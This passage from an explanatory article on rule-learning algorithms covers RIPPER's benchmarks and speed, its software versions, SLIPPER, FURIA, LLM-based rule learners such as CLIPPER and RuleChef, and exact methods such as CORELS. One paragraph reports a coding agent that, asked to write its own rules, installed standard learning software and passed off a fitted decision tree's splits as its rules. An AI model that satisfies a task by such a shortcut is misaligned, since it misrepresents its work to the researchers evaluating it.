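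The order also matters when reading the rules. The rules for B only had to work on people the rules for A didn't cover, so someone who reads one of them on its own may misapply it, as with the shortened line in the car example.

When two classes are equally common, Cohen's procedure does not determine which comes first. This matters most for data with many small classes. One of his test problems, a hearing-disorder dataset called audiology, has 226 training examples in 24 classes. Pentaho's *JRip*, a description of Weka's program, names audiology as a case where the order of equally common classes still causes small differences between that program and the original RIPPER.

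A condition fails when the value it tests is missing, so missing data also makes RIPPER more likely to predict the default class. A patient of unknown age fails both "age at most 40" and "age at least 41". In the example, a sick patient with an incomplete record is therefore more likely to be classified as healthy.

### What each change added

Cohen tested the successive versions on 37 problems, including medical diagnosis, forest fires, weather, equipment failure and DNA sequences. Thirteen of the problems involved sorting short texts into categories. Training sets ranged from 57 to 5,000 examples. For problems without a test set, he repeated tenfold cross-validation ten times.

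For each problem, Cohen divided his program's error rate by that of C4.5rules, so a ratio below 1 means his program made fewer errors. The averages in the table exclude the mushroom data, where error rates are so close to zero that the ratios become extreme. In the last column, each group of similar problems, such as the ten text problems from one source, counts as one problem.

| Version | Wins-losses-ties against C4.5rules | Average error ratio | Ratio with similar problems grouped |
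|---|---|---|---|
| IREP with its original stopping test | 9-28-0 | 1.71 | 1.93 |
| IREP with the 50% test | 11-23-3 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| IREP\* | 16-21-0 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| RIPPER (one round of revision) | 20-15-2 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| RIPPER2 (two rounds) | 21-15-1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

IREP made 13% more errors than C4.5rules. The new pruning measure and stopping test in IREP\* reduced the excess to 6%, and one round of revision reduced it to 1%. With a second round, RIPPER made slightly fewer errors than C4.5rules. Direct comparisons support the first two steps. IREP\* beat IREP on 28 problems and lost on 8, and RIPPER beat IREP\* on 28 and lost on 7. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes in IREP\*, because Cohen reports no run that combines the new stopping test with the old pruning measure.

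Counting wins can be misleading. Cohen also ran FOIL without pruning, which overfits the data. It beat C4.5rules on 17 problems and lost on 20, a slightly better record than that of IREP\*. But its errors were on average 17% higher than those of C4.5rules, compared with 6% higher for IREP\*, because it lost by wider margins.

The results suggest that RIPPER2 and C4.5rules were about equally accurate on these problems. RIPPER2's small lead was not statistically significant, and it disappears when similar problems count as one. RIPPER2 did better than C4.5's pruned decision trees on 23 problems and worse on 12, though its average error was only about 1% lower.

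RIPPER2's weakness on data sets of up to 150 examples (a ratio of 1.051, against 0.944 on the larger ones) makes sense, because setting a third of the data aside for pruning does more harm when there is little data. But neither ratio is very reliable. Only eight problems had 150 examples or fewer, and five of those were versions of the same bridge data. The ratio for larger sets includes the mushroom data, on which RIPPER2 made almost no errors. Cohen's other averages imply that without the mushroom data the ratio would be about 0.98, an advantage of 2% rather than 6%.

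### Why RIPPER was so much faster

Since accuracy was about equal, speed was the main reason to prefer RIPPER. Cohen measured speed on artificial data in which an example is positive if it satisfies "a and b", "b and c and d" or "d and e and f and g". He added 12 irrelevant attributes and 20% noise. With 500,000 examples, RIPPER2 took 61 minutes of computing time and IREP took 7 minutes. Cohen extrapolated that C4.5rules would take 79 years.

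The 79 years cover only turning a tree into rules. C4.5 learned a decision tree from the same 500,000 examples in less than 400 seconds, which is about as long as IREP took and much less than RIPPER2 took.

RIPPER2's running time, like IREP's, grows almost in proportion to the number of examples. Revision made the program about nine times slower on this problem, but that factor does not increase with more data. C4.5rules takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the data makes it about eight times slower.

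Cohen attributes this to the size of the model each program starts from. C4.5rules begins with the rules from an unpruned decision tree. On noisy data, the tree grows extra branches to fit the wrong labels, so the number of rules is proportional to the number of examples, m. C4.5rules then searches from several subsets of these rules: none, all, and random selections of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. From each subset, it adds or deletes one rule at a time to reduce the description length.

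Every starting point except the empty one is therefore far too large, as in REP. The program needs about m changes to reach the right size, and at each step it compares about m possible changes. If the work of checking each change also grows with m, the total work grows with m³.

RIPPER starts with the rule set from IREP\*, which usually has about as many rules as the correct one. A round of revision takes time proportional to the number of examples and the number of rules. Cohen also conjectured that starting near the right size produces better rules on large noisy data, because a greedy search that has to make thousands of deletions has more chances to go wrong. The figure for larger data sets supports this only weakly once the mushroom data are excluded.

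### The programs in use today

Most people who run RIPPER today use a later program based on Cohen's description. The best known is JRip, which Xin Xu and Eibe Frank wrote in Java for Weka, a free collection of machine-learning programs. RDocumentation's *Weka classifier rules* describes an interface for running the same code from the statistical language R. KEEL, another collection, has its own version based on both Cohen's paper and Weka's code.

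The main alternative in Python is wittgenstein, by Ilan Moscovitz. piwheels' *wittgenstein* lists releases from February 2019 to April 2023, and PyPI Stats' *wittgenstein* shows a later version with about 3,800 downloads in 30 days. PyPI's *Ruleset covering algorithms for explainable machine learning* gives an example in which the program learns to recognise Democrats in the US Congress from their votes. It predicts "Democrat" for anyone who voted against a freeze on physicians' fees, or who voted for the budget resolution and for cutting the synthetic fuels corporation but against a ban on anti-satellite tests.

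The standard settings of the two programs are close to Cohen's:

| Setting | JRip | wittgenstein |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data used for pruning | one third | 33% |
| Rounds of revision | 2 | 2 |
| Margin before stopping | 64 bits | 64 bits |
| Classes | two or more | one positive class against the rest |

Weka's *JRip* has other settings that can change the result. By default, it requires the examples in a split to have a total weight of at least 2, or two examples if all count equally. It also applies the 50% test and starts its random splits from the same seed, 1, on every run, so repeating a run doesn't show how much the rules would change with another split. A single run with the default seed gives a researcher less information than Cohen had from his averages.

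JRip deliberately differs from the original program in some details. According to Weka's documentation, the original seems to contain two bugs that slightly affect its accuracy and the size of its rule sets, and JRip avoids them. The bugs are not identified there. Xu and Frank compared the two programs on Cohen's artificial problem and on standard data sets, and found their accuracy, size and running time quite comparable.

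Anyone who programs RIPPER from Cohen's own documents also has to choose between two versions of the formula for encoding errors, because the text and the program listing in his patent application differ on one term. When the uncovered group is larger, the text uses the share of errors among the covered examples for the last part of the message, as the method requires. The listing uses the share among the uncovered examples. This changes the description length and so can lead to different rules. Weka's code also takes the expected share of false positives among the errors as an input, instead of assuming that it is half.

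These differences make it hard to compare results across studies. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) uses wittgenstein with default settings as "RIPPER", while *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) uses Weka's version under the same name. If RIPPER does better in one study than in another, the difference in programs may be part of the reason. Running times are even less comparable. According to wittgenstein's PyPI page, one update in May 2020 made training about 10 to 100 times faster.

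Settings can matter as much as the choice of program. *On the Trade-off Between Consistency and Coverage in Multi-label Rule Learning Heuristics* (2019) tests JRip on problems where an example can belong to several categories. It reports results with pruning and revision, with pruning alone, and with neither. Pruning clearly improved JRip's predictions. The study's new methods tended to beat JRip when it pruned its rules but did not revise them, which is a weaker baseline than the RIPPER2 that Cohen recommended.

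## Rules that vote, from SLIPPER to rules written by language models

RIPPER predicts using the first rule in its list that covers a case. Pruning, the stopping test and revision affect which rules end up in the list, but not how the list makes a prediction. With two classes, RIPPER predicts the positive class if any rule matches, whether that rule was right about 95% of the training examples it covered or only 60%, and a second matching rule doesn't change the prediction.

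The alternative is to give each rule a number for its reliability and add up the numbers of all the rules that cover the case. Suppose a program for diagnosing a disease starts every patient at −1.1 and has one rule worth 0.88 and another worth 0.45. If only the first rule covers a patient, the total is −0.22, and if only the second does, it is −0.65. The program predicts "healthy" in both cases because the total is negative. If both rules cover the patient, the total is 0.23, and the program predicts the disease.

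Four years after RIPPER, Cohen and Singer's *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner* introduced SLIPPER (Simple Learner with Iterative Pruning to Produce Error Reduction), a program that learns rules of this kind.

### How SLIPPER learns weighted rules

SLIPPER replaces separate-and-conquer with *boosting*, which builds a classifier out of many simple ones and makes each new one concentrate on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong or left out. Each of the n training examples has a weight. The weights start out equal, at 1/n, and always add up to 1. One round goes as follows:

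1. Split the examples at random into a growing set with about two thirds of the total weight and a pruning set with the rest.
2. Grow a rule by adding whichever condition gives the highest √p − √q, where p is the total weight of the positive examples that the rule covers and q is that of the negative ones.
3. Shorten the rule on the pruning set by deleting conditions from the end, as RIPPER does.
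4. Compare the result with the *default rule*, which covers every example, and keep the better of the two.
5. Give the rule a confidence of ½ ln((p + ε)/(q + ε)), with p and q now measured on all the training examples and ε = 1/(2n).
6. Lower the weights of the covered examples that the rule gets right, raise the weights of those it gets wrong, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

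Suppose there are 200 examples, and the first rule covers 60 positives and 10 negatives. Each example weighs 0.005, so p = 0.30, q = 0.05 and ε = 0.0025. The confidence is ½ ln(0.3025/0.0525), about 0.88. SLIPPER divides the weight of each covered positive by e^0.88, about 2.4, and multiplies the weight of each covered negative by the same number. After rescaling, each covered positive has 0.23% of the total weight, each uncovered example has 0.56%, and each covered negative has 1.34%.

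RIPPER would have removed all 70 covered examples. SLIPPER keeps them, but each of the ten covered negatives now weighs more than any other example, so SLIPPER heavily penalizes a later rule that covers them. The 60 covered positives together now weigh almost exactly as much as the ten covered negatives. The first rule is therefore hardly better than chance on the new weights, and the next round has to find a different rule.

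The growing score and the confidence formula both come from one calculation. If a rule has confidence C, the total weight after step 6, before rescaling, is

Z = (1 − p − q) + p × e^(−C) + q × e^C

Robert Schapire and Singer had shown that a boosting program reduces its training error fastest if it makes Z as small as possible in each round. For a given rule, Z is smallest when C = ½ ln(p/q), which makes Z equal to 1 − (√p − √q)². The best rule is therefore the one with the largest √p − √q. In the example this is 0.32, so Z is about 0.895. Without the ε, a rule that covers no negatives would have infinite confidence. For pruning, SLIPPER uses the formula for Z again, but takes C from the growing set and p and q from the pruning set. A rule that looked reliable on the growing set therefore scores badly if it covers many negatives in the pruning set.

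This score avoids two mistakes of the earlier pruning measures. IREP ranks the rule with 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives above the one with 1,000 positives and a single negative. With equal weights, SLIPPER's score is proportional to 13.1 for the first rule and 30.6 for the second. RIPPER's measure ranks a rule that covers only one positive example above both, but on the same scale that rule scores 1.

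SLIPPER's default rule is the only one that predicts the negative class. It counts in every prediction, so the other rules have to outweigh it to predict the positive class, whereas RIPPER uses its default class only when no rule applies. SLIPPER can choose the default rule in several rounds of boosting, and at the end it merges identical rules by adding their confidences. Rules that don't cover a case contribute nothing to its total, unlike in an earlier boosted rule learner by Freund and Schapire, where all the rules (100 in their experiments) affected every prediction.

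The only setting in SLIPPER is the number of rounds, since it has no description length, 64-bit margin or revision step. The program tests up to 100 rounds in fivefold cross-validation on the training data, then runs the number with the lowest average error on all the training data.

### Fewer errors, three times as many rules

Cohen and Singer tested SLIPPER on 32 problems with two classes, using 16 while developing the program and keeping the other 16 for a final check. SLIPPER made fewer errors than RIPPER on 20 problems, more on 9 and the same number on 3. Its error rate was about 4% lower on average, in relative terms. On the 16 problems kept for the final check, it won 11, lost 4 and tied 1, so tuning the program to the test problems doesn't explain the result. Its record over all 32 problems falls just short of the usual 95% level of statistical significance.

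On one problem from the telephone company AT&T, SLIPPER did much worse than the other learners, with an error rate of 26.6% against RIPPER's 21.3%. SLIPPER was also much slower than RIPPER, partly because of the cross-validation, though its running time grew no faster than n log n. Its rule sets averaged 17.8 rules, compared with 6.0 for RIPPER, and a reader also has to keep track of the weights.

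### FURIA: soft thresholds and no default class

*FURIA* (Fuzzy Unordered Rule Induction Algorithm; Hühn and Hüllermeier, 2009) modifies RIPPER to learn a set of rules for every class, including the most common one, against all the others. The order of the classes therefore no longer matters, and a case that matches no rule doesn't automatically go to the most common class.

FURIA also softens the thresholds on numeric columns. RIPPER's condition "age at most 50" holds for someone aged 50 and fails for someone aged 51. In FURIA, the same condition might hold fully up to 50 and then fade to nothing at 80, so a person aged 60 satisfies it to a degree of two thirds. FURIA chooses where a condition fades out by trying the values beyond the threshold that occur in the training data and keeping the one that gives the highest share of positives, with partly covered examples counting in part. If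 a rule has several conditions, FURIA multiplies their degrees.

Each rule also has a weight, roughly its precision on the training data. The rule "A and C" from the earlier example covers 45 positives and 3 negatives, in a table where 30% of the examples are positive. FURIA adds two imaginary examples in the same 30:70 mix, so the weight is (45 + 0.6)/(48 + 2) = 0.91. If a new case satisfies the rule to a degree of two thirds, the rule adds 0.91 × 2/3 = 0.61 to the total for its class. FURIA predicts the class with the highest total.

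A case that no rule covers needs separate treatment. FURIA shortens each rule just enough to cover it, by cutting the rule off before the first condition that the case fails. It then scores the shortened rules by

(p + 1)/(p + n + 2) × (k + 1)/(m + 2)

where p and n are the positive and negative training examples that the shortened rule covers, m is the original number of conditions and k is the number that remain. If a case fails only the last of three conditions, the second factor is 3/5. If it fails the first, nothing of the rule remains and the factor is 1/5. As with RIPPER's pruning, this relies on the earlier conditions being the more important ones. In the experiments, about one test case in eight matched no rule, and shortening the rules was more accurate than predicting the most common class on 42 of 45 data sets.

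Hühn and Hüllermeier compared FURIA with Weka's RIPPER on those 45 data sets, using 100 random splits of each into training and test data. FURIA was more accurate on 42 and less accurate on 3. On average, its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher. The largest gain was on a vowel-recognition problem with 11 classes, where RIPPER's accuracy was 64.7% and FURIA's was 75.4%.

Soft thresholds explain only a small part of this. A variant that readjusts the thresholds in the same way but keeps them sharp also beat RIPPER on 42 data sets. Full FURIA was only 0.4 points more accurate than this variant on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from the other changes, including the separate rule sets, the weights, the treatment of uncovered cases and learning the initial rules without pruning. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

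The choice of data probably helped FURIA, because soft thresholds have no effect on columns of named values, and Hühn and Hüllermeier used only tables with at least as many numeric columns as columns of that kind. FURIA also needed more rules than RIPPER (25.4 against 15.5 on average) and longer ones (2.5 conditions against 1.7), and it took about 3.4 times as long to train.

### SLIPPER against eleven other learners

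In October 2026 William Cohen returned to SLIPPER with two co-authors in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026). They first compared 12 interpretable learners to find the strongest, using eight tables that other researchers had chosen as suitable for interpretable models. The tasks include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a customer will leave a telephone company, a patient will have a stroke or water is safe to drink. The comparison took 4,510 runs, with up to five training sizes and ten random training samples for each size.

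SLIPPER was the best of the rule learners, followed by CORELS, which searches for a provably optimal rule list. RIPPER, in the wittgenstein version, did worse than both. With 250 training examples, SLIPPER's average error on the eight tables was 23.1%, compared with 22.2% for RuleFit, which combines rules with a linear formula, and 22.4% for a sum of 15 one-condition trees ("boosted stumps"). With 1,200 examples, the three were within 0.3 points of each other. These results don't quite support Kumar and colleagues' description of SLIPPER as the strongest baseline overall.

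These averages also hide cases where a learner found nothing. On the stroke data, SLIPPER and CORELS both had an error of exactly 4.9% in every run with 1,200 examples. That is almost certainly the share of patients who had a stroke, which is the error a program gets by predicting "no stroke" for everybody.

The paper plots RIPPER's error rates but omits them from its tables of results for each data set. The closest stand-in is a separate-and-conquer version of the paper's program, which grows rules using a score like FOIL gain and prunes them on held-back examples, but lacks RIPPER's revision step. On the seven data sets large enough for the comparison, its average error with 1,200 examples was 23.9%, compared with 22.0% for SLIPPER.

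Only part of that difference comes from adding up weighted rules. Kumar and colleagues found that their separate-and-conquer version sometimes pruned a rule so much that it failed the acceptance test, which ended the search. After they changed the growing score and kept pruning from producing such rules, the error fell to 22.8%. That leaves a gap of 0.8 points, less than half the original 1.9.

### CLIPPER: a language model proposes each rule

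The main subject of the paper is a new program, CLIPPER (Coding LLMs used for Iterative Prompting to Produce Error Reduction). It keeps SLIPPER's boosting loop but replaces the greedy search for conditions with a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. In each round, CLIPPER does the following:

1. It draws up to 100 training examples, with heavier ones more likely to be chosen.
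2. It sends them to the language model as a table with column names, classes and weights, and asks for one rule in the form of a short Python function.
3. It runs the function on *all* the training examples to find p and q. If the rule improves the classifier more than the default rule would, CLIPPER keeps it and calculates its confidence. Otherwise it adjusts the default rule.
4. It changes the weights as SLIPPER does.

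The finished classifier consists of these functions and their confidences. It makes predictions without the language model, so each one costs almost nothing. One training run cost about $0.04 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the small Google model used in most experiments.

In the basic version, the language model gets no statistics for the full training set. In another version, it can submit up to six drafts of each rule and receive p and q for each draft on the whole training set. A third version adds *hints* to the prompt, which give the best single condition that SLIPPER's search can find for each column, along with its coverage.

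A saved run on census data shows how the model uses the first kind of help. The task was to recognise people with an income above $50,000. The model submitted four drafts:

| Draft rule | p | q | √p − √q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married, at least 13 on the education scale | 0.158 | 0.026 | 0.235 |
| The same, and works at least 40 hours a week | 0.141 | 0.021 | 0.231 |
| Capital gain above $7,000 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.316 |
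| The second draft, and aged at least 30 | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.250 |

The model returned the fourth draft. The age condition removes some negatives and no positives, so this draft improves on the second. But the capital-gain rule scored best on SLIPPER's measure (last column), and a greedy search would have chosen it. The model may have chosen the broader rule because the prompt specifies a large group with more positives than negatives. A poor choice matters less in this loop than in separate-and-conquer, because the examples stay in the training set and a later round can still add the capital-gain rule.

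### Results on tables

Kumar and colleagues also ran SLIPPER on samples of 100 examples per round to compare the model fairly with the greedy search. CLIPPER had the lower average error at all nine training sizes. With 1,200 training examples, its average error was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for SLIPPER.

SLIPPER doesn't need to work from samples, though, and when it used all the training data, it overtook the basic version of CLIPPER at roughly 500 examples. Giving the language model larger samples didn't help; in tests on other data sets, going from 100 to 400 examples slightly increased the error, from 20.5% to 20.9%. With hints, however, CLIPPER beat full-data SLIPPER at eight of the nine training-set sizes. The exception was 2,000 examples, where CLIPPER's error was 21.6% and SLIPPER's was 21.3%.

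These are the average errors on the seven larger tables with 1,200 training examples:

| Learner | Average error |
|---|---|
| Boosted stumps | 21.7% |
| CLIPPER with hints | 21.7% |
| RuleFit | 21.8% |
| SLIPPER, all examples | 22.0% |
| CLIPPER, samples of 100, no hints | 22.5% |
| Separate-and-conquer, after the changes | 22.8% |
| CORELS | 23.0% |
| SLIPPER, samples of 100 | 23.4% |
| Separate-and-conquer, original version | 23.9% |

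CLIPPER with hints also beat RIPPER at all five sizes where the paper compares them. But its lead over SLIPPER is small, and its hints come from SLIPPER's search, so the best version combines the two methods. That version does no better here than 15 one-condition trees, which need no language model.

### Results on text

The advantage is much larger on text. Kumar and colleagues used five standard data sets: spam in text messages and in YouTube comments, and positive and negative reviews from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp. SLIPPER can only test whether a text contains a certain word, while CLIPPER could read the full text and write *regular expressions*, which are patterns that match strings of characters, such as a number followed by "-year-old". With 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%. The best of the other learners, a type of decision tree called HS-Tree,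 averaged 21.3%.

Regular expressions account for little of this gain. When CLIPPER was limited to SLIPPER's word tests, its error was 16.4%, so most of the gain came from choosing better words. In a few hundred short reviews, many useful words occur only once or twice. A greedy search can't distinguish them from words that occur in positive reviews by chance, but a language model has already learned that "delightful" is praise.

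The average also includes SLIPPER's exceptional failure on the YouTube comments, where its error rose from 23.4% with 100 examples to 34.0% with 750. CLIPPER's error there was 8.3% and HS-Tree's was 6.6%. Without this data set, CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER shrinks from 11.2 points to 7.7, which is still large.

With enough examples, the ordinary search can become as accurate. In one experiment, the programs used a patient's notes to choose which of 55 medical calculators was needed, such as a formula for kidney function. With 220 training notes, CLIPPER chose correctly for 23.9% of the test notes and SLIPPER for 18.6%. With 3,302 training notes, SLIPPER chose correctly for 30.9% and CLIPPER for 28.5%.

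A language model can also write rules that SLIPPER cannot express. Kumar and colleagues had CLIPPER learn functions that extract values from patients' notes, such as age or sodium level. One function finds a blood platelet count given in thousands and multiplies it by 1,000. The functions found 91.4% of the requested values, and 96.1% of the values they returned were correct. Patterns that the researchers wrote with the help of a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, found 93.7% of the requested values, and 97.0% of the values they returned were correct.

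### One rule at a time or all at once

A simpler way to use a language model is to show it the examples once and ask for a complete classifier. Kumar and colleagues tested this with the same model, the same sample size and the same tool for checking coverage. They also tested the language model in a separate-and-conquer loop. The table gives average errors on the seven tables:

| How the language model is used | 100 examples | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
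|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting (CLIPPER) | 24.8% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Separate-and-conquer | 24.4% | 23.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Complete classifier at once | 25.4% | 23.9% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.2% |

Asking for the whole classifier at once was worse at every training-set size, and its error stopped falling after 250 examples. The model received only one sample of 100 examples, whereas the two loops draw a new sample for every rule. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the loops also use more computing time. In addition, if a complete classifier fails the acceptance test, only the default class remains.

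The first two rows are surprising because reweighting the examples instead of removing them made almost no difference for the language model, although boosting was clearly better than separate-and-conquer for SLIPPER's greedy search. So weighted rules don't explain CLIPPER's performance. A possible explanation is that a language model's rules rest partly on general knowledge, so their quality drops less when few examples remain.

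Results vary widely when language models write rules without any training examples. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asked eight language models for rules to sort COVID-19 patients by urgency. They compared these with rules that experienced clinicians had written for a system used in two hospitals. Once the prompts named the variables, the models' rules gave the same urgency level as the clinicians' rules in 32% to 82% of cases on average, depending on the model and the prompt. Several of these models are now old, but the range shows why it helps to check each rule against data.

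Coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and inspect files, offer another approach. Kumar and colleagues gave several of them 250 training examples and asked for a readable classifier. The best, a model called Sol, had an average error of 20.7%, compared with 23.5% for CLIPPER on the same samples. But according to the logs, Sol had installed ordinary machine-learning software in 10 of 24 runs, including wittgenstein's RIPPER in one case. In one run it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree's splits into its answer as if-then rules. The experiment was meant to test whether agents could write rules themselves, so Kumar and colleagues forbade this and repeated the runs. The error rose to 22.9%, which suggests that a strong agent produces more accurate rules when it can also use conventional learning algorithms.

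### RuleChef: write the rules, then repair them

Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, take a different approach to rules for text. Their program asks a language model for a set of rules, usually regular expressions, tests them on held-back examples, groups the mistakes by type and asks the model for corrections. It accepts a correction only if the rules' F1 on the held-back examples does not fall or their precision rises. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the share of the positive cases that the rules find.)

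When two rules disagree, RuleChef follows the one with the higher priority instead of adding the rules up as CLIPPER does. If the priorities are equal, it follows the rule with the higher precision on the held-back examples. It lowers the precision of rules with little evidence, so a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 doesn't outrank one that was right 95 times out of 100.

The held-back examples do the same job as RIPPER's pruning set, and they proved just as necessary. Kovács and colleagues tested the program on finding personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. For items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, the first set of rules had an F1 of 74.2. Repairing the rules without the held-back test lowered this to 63.2, because the corrections fitted the particular mistakes the model had seen. Repairing them with the test raised it to 83.5.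 For names, places and other items that depend on meaning, F1 rose from 7.4 to 38.2 without the test and to 44.4 with it. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by about 3 points.

People can correct the rules too. One rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. The authors added a sentence telling the model not to match case numbers, along with comments on two other rules. After 92 seconds and two calls to the model, F1 for quantities had risen from 5.7 to 35.6.

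RuleChef and CLIPPER share a benchmark of questions from bank customers, which a program must sort into five types, such as exchange rates or card deliveries. In RuleChef's own test, its 126 rules answered 62.5% of 200 questions, and 97.6% of those answers were correct. The language model, when asked directly, sorted 98% of all the questions correctly.

Kumar and colleagues ran both programs on this benchmark with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using RuleChef's own script and settings. CLIPPER made fewer errors in all 50 runs. With 200 training questions and the coverage tool, its error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. RuleChef's rules covered only about half the questions, because it usually replaced its first rules with one broad pattern for each type.

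The size of this gap depends on how one counts questions that no rule covers. Kumar and colleagues assigned them to the most common type, which is usually wrong when there are five types. RuleChef is meant to pass such questions to a language model or another classifier and use its rules only for high-confidence cases. For that use, its precision matters more than its overall error. The comparison still shows that CLIPPER is far better as a complete classifier. RuleChef's own test, which used a different language model, Kimi K2, also supports this conclusion. Its rules classified 61% of all the questions correctly in that test, while CLIPPER with the coverage tool classified 85% correctly after training on only 50 questions.

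### Knowledge of the subject or memory of the benchmark

A language model may have learned from its training data that telephone customers with monthly contracts leave more often than those with yearly ones. That data may also have included the benchmark, or web pages that discuss which of its columns matter. Either general knowledge or memory of the benchmark would lower CLIPPER's error, but memory of the benchmark would not help with a company's own new data.

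To measure how much CLIPPER relies on what the names mean, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of the tables, columns, classes and categories with meaningless codes, such as "a01" for a column, but left the numbers unchanged. With 250 examples, the average error on the eight tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The error rose most for drinking water (3.3 points) and telephone customers (2.7 points), and fell by 2.2 points for college attendance.

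SLIPPER's error is 23.0% with samples of 100 and 23.1% with all the examples, whether or not the names are meaningful, because it doesn't use their meaning. Without meaningful names, CLIPPER was worse than the greedy search it replaces, so its whole advantage on these tables depended on the names. Real names would help a model recall a benchmark as well as reason about the subject, so this doesn't settle where the advantage comes from.

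A more direct test for leaked data used a collection of 1,138 abstracts of economics papers about inflation. The task is to tell which papers use machine learning or other AI methods. The collection came out in February 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview* (2026) gives January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could have read the abstracts, which are older, but probably not the labels.

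| Learner | 50 examples | 200 examples | 750 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER, full text | 13.2% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| CLIPPER, word tests only | 13.6% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| SLIPPER, word tests only | 17.7% | 10.9% | 8.4% |

CLIPPER with the full text was the most accurate at every size, so its success on text can't all come from memorised labels. But its lead was much smaller than on the five older public benchmarks. With 750 examples it made 18% fewer errors than SLIPPER, compared with 43% fewer on the older benchmarks. With word tests alone, it was slightly worse than SLIPPER, whereas it had been almost ten points better on the older benchmarks.

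Either leaked labels or the task itself could explain this difference. Papers that use machine learning tend to contain a few telltale terms, which a greedy search can find easily, whereas people praise or criticise films in many different ways. One data set with 285 test abstracts can't distinguish between the two explanations, since a lead of 1.5 points is about four abstracts. Kumar and colleagues did not run a similar test on a table published after the cutoff, so memorised data could still account for some of CLIPPER's small lead on tabular data.

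## Replacing greedy search with exact optimisation or gradient descent

RIPPER searches greedily, and even its revision step changes only one rule at a time. Researchers have tried two replacements that use more computing power. Exact methods look for the best rules under a stated criterion and can prove that they have found them. Gradient methods adjust all the rules together, as in neural network training. If greedy search is the main reason RIPPER loses accuracy, both methods should be clearly more accurate.

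### CORELS: proving that no better list exists

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). One of their examples predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years:

1. If age = 18–20 and sex = male, then yes.
2. If age = 21–23 and prior offences = 2–3, then yes.
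3. If prior offences > 3, then yes.
4. Otherwise, no.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

where the user chooses λ and the default doesn't count as a rule. With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.01, each rule costs as much as ten errors.

CORELS chooses its rules from a fixed list of candidates, which another program draws up beforehand. With 100 candidates, there are about 970,000 ordered lists of three rules and 9 billion of five. CORELS avoids checking most of them by using *branch and bound*. It extends unfinished lists by one candidate at a time and calculates the lowest value any continuation could reach. If this is higher than the value of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its continuations.

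This works because later rules in a list can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and makes 120 errors on 1,000 people, for a value of 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. Suppose also that an unfinished list has two rules that together misclassify 140 of the people they cover. Its value will be at least 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16 even if everyone else gets the right prediction, so CORELS can discard it.

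Two further checks save time. A rule that decides only nine cases can prevent at most nine errors, which is less than the penalty of ten for adding it, so no optimal list contains it. If two unfinished lists cover the same people, for example because they have the same rules in a different order, CORELS continues only the more accurate one. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this check.

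CORELS proves that its answer is the best once it has examined or ruled out every list. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that, given enough time and memory, the search order affects only the speed. On tables with thousands of rows and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and finished the proof in about ten minutes.

CORELS's proof of optimality applies only to the training data and the candidate rules it is given. Someone has to divide numeric columns into ranges such as "age 18–20" first, and CORELS can't then split at 19, even if that would be best. RIPPER tries every value in the column as a possible split. On tables with many columns, CORELS's search may also take too long to finish. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes how CORELS can then stop at a set limit and return a list that may not be optimal.

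In cross-validation, CORELS was at least as accurate as the greedy tree learners CART and C4.5. It did better than RIPPER in tests by Kumar and colleagues, but slightly worse in the benchmark of *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, which limited CORELS to 100,000 search steps.

### CLASSY: a different criterion, still greedy

In *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019), Proença and van Leeuwen kept the greedy search but changed its criterion. Their program, CLASSY, uses description length to build the whole list, whereas RIPPER grows its rules by FOIL gain. Each CLASSY rule gives a probability for every class instead of predicting a single class.

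CLASSY was about as accurate as other interpretable classifiers, although the researchers tuned all the others and CLASSY needed no tuning. Lists that compressed the training data more also tended to predict better, which supports using description length as a criterion. CLASSY scored two points higher than RIPPER in the benchmark that put RIPPER slightly ahead of CORELS. This version of CLASSY used a beam search that kept between 25 and 100 unfinished rules at each step, so the wider search may explain part of the gain.

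### Integer programming: all the rules at once

CORELS builds a list from ready-made rules, whereas *integer programming* can choose the individual conditions of all the rules together. The researcher describes the problem using whole-number variables, usually limited to 0 or 1, and linear constraints on them. A general-purpose solver then looks for values that minimise a given total, again using branch and bound. *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (Hong and Chen, 2026) reports that better solvers and computers have made such problems about 800 billion times faster to solve over the last few decades.

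Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, apply this to rule sets for one class. They fix the maximum number of rules in advance. For each rule and each possible condition, a variable is 1 if the rule contains the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The constraints then count the errors:

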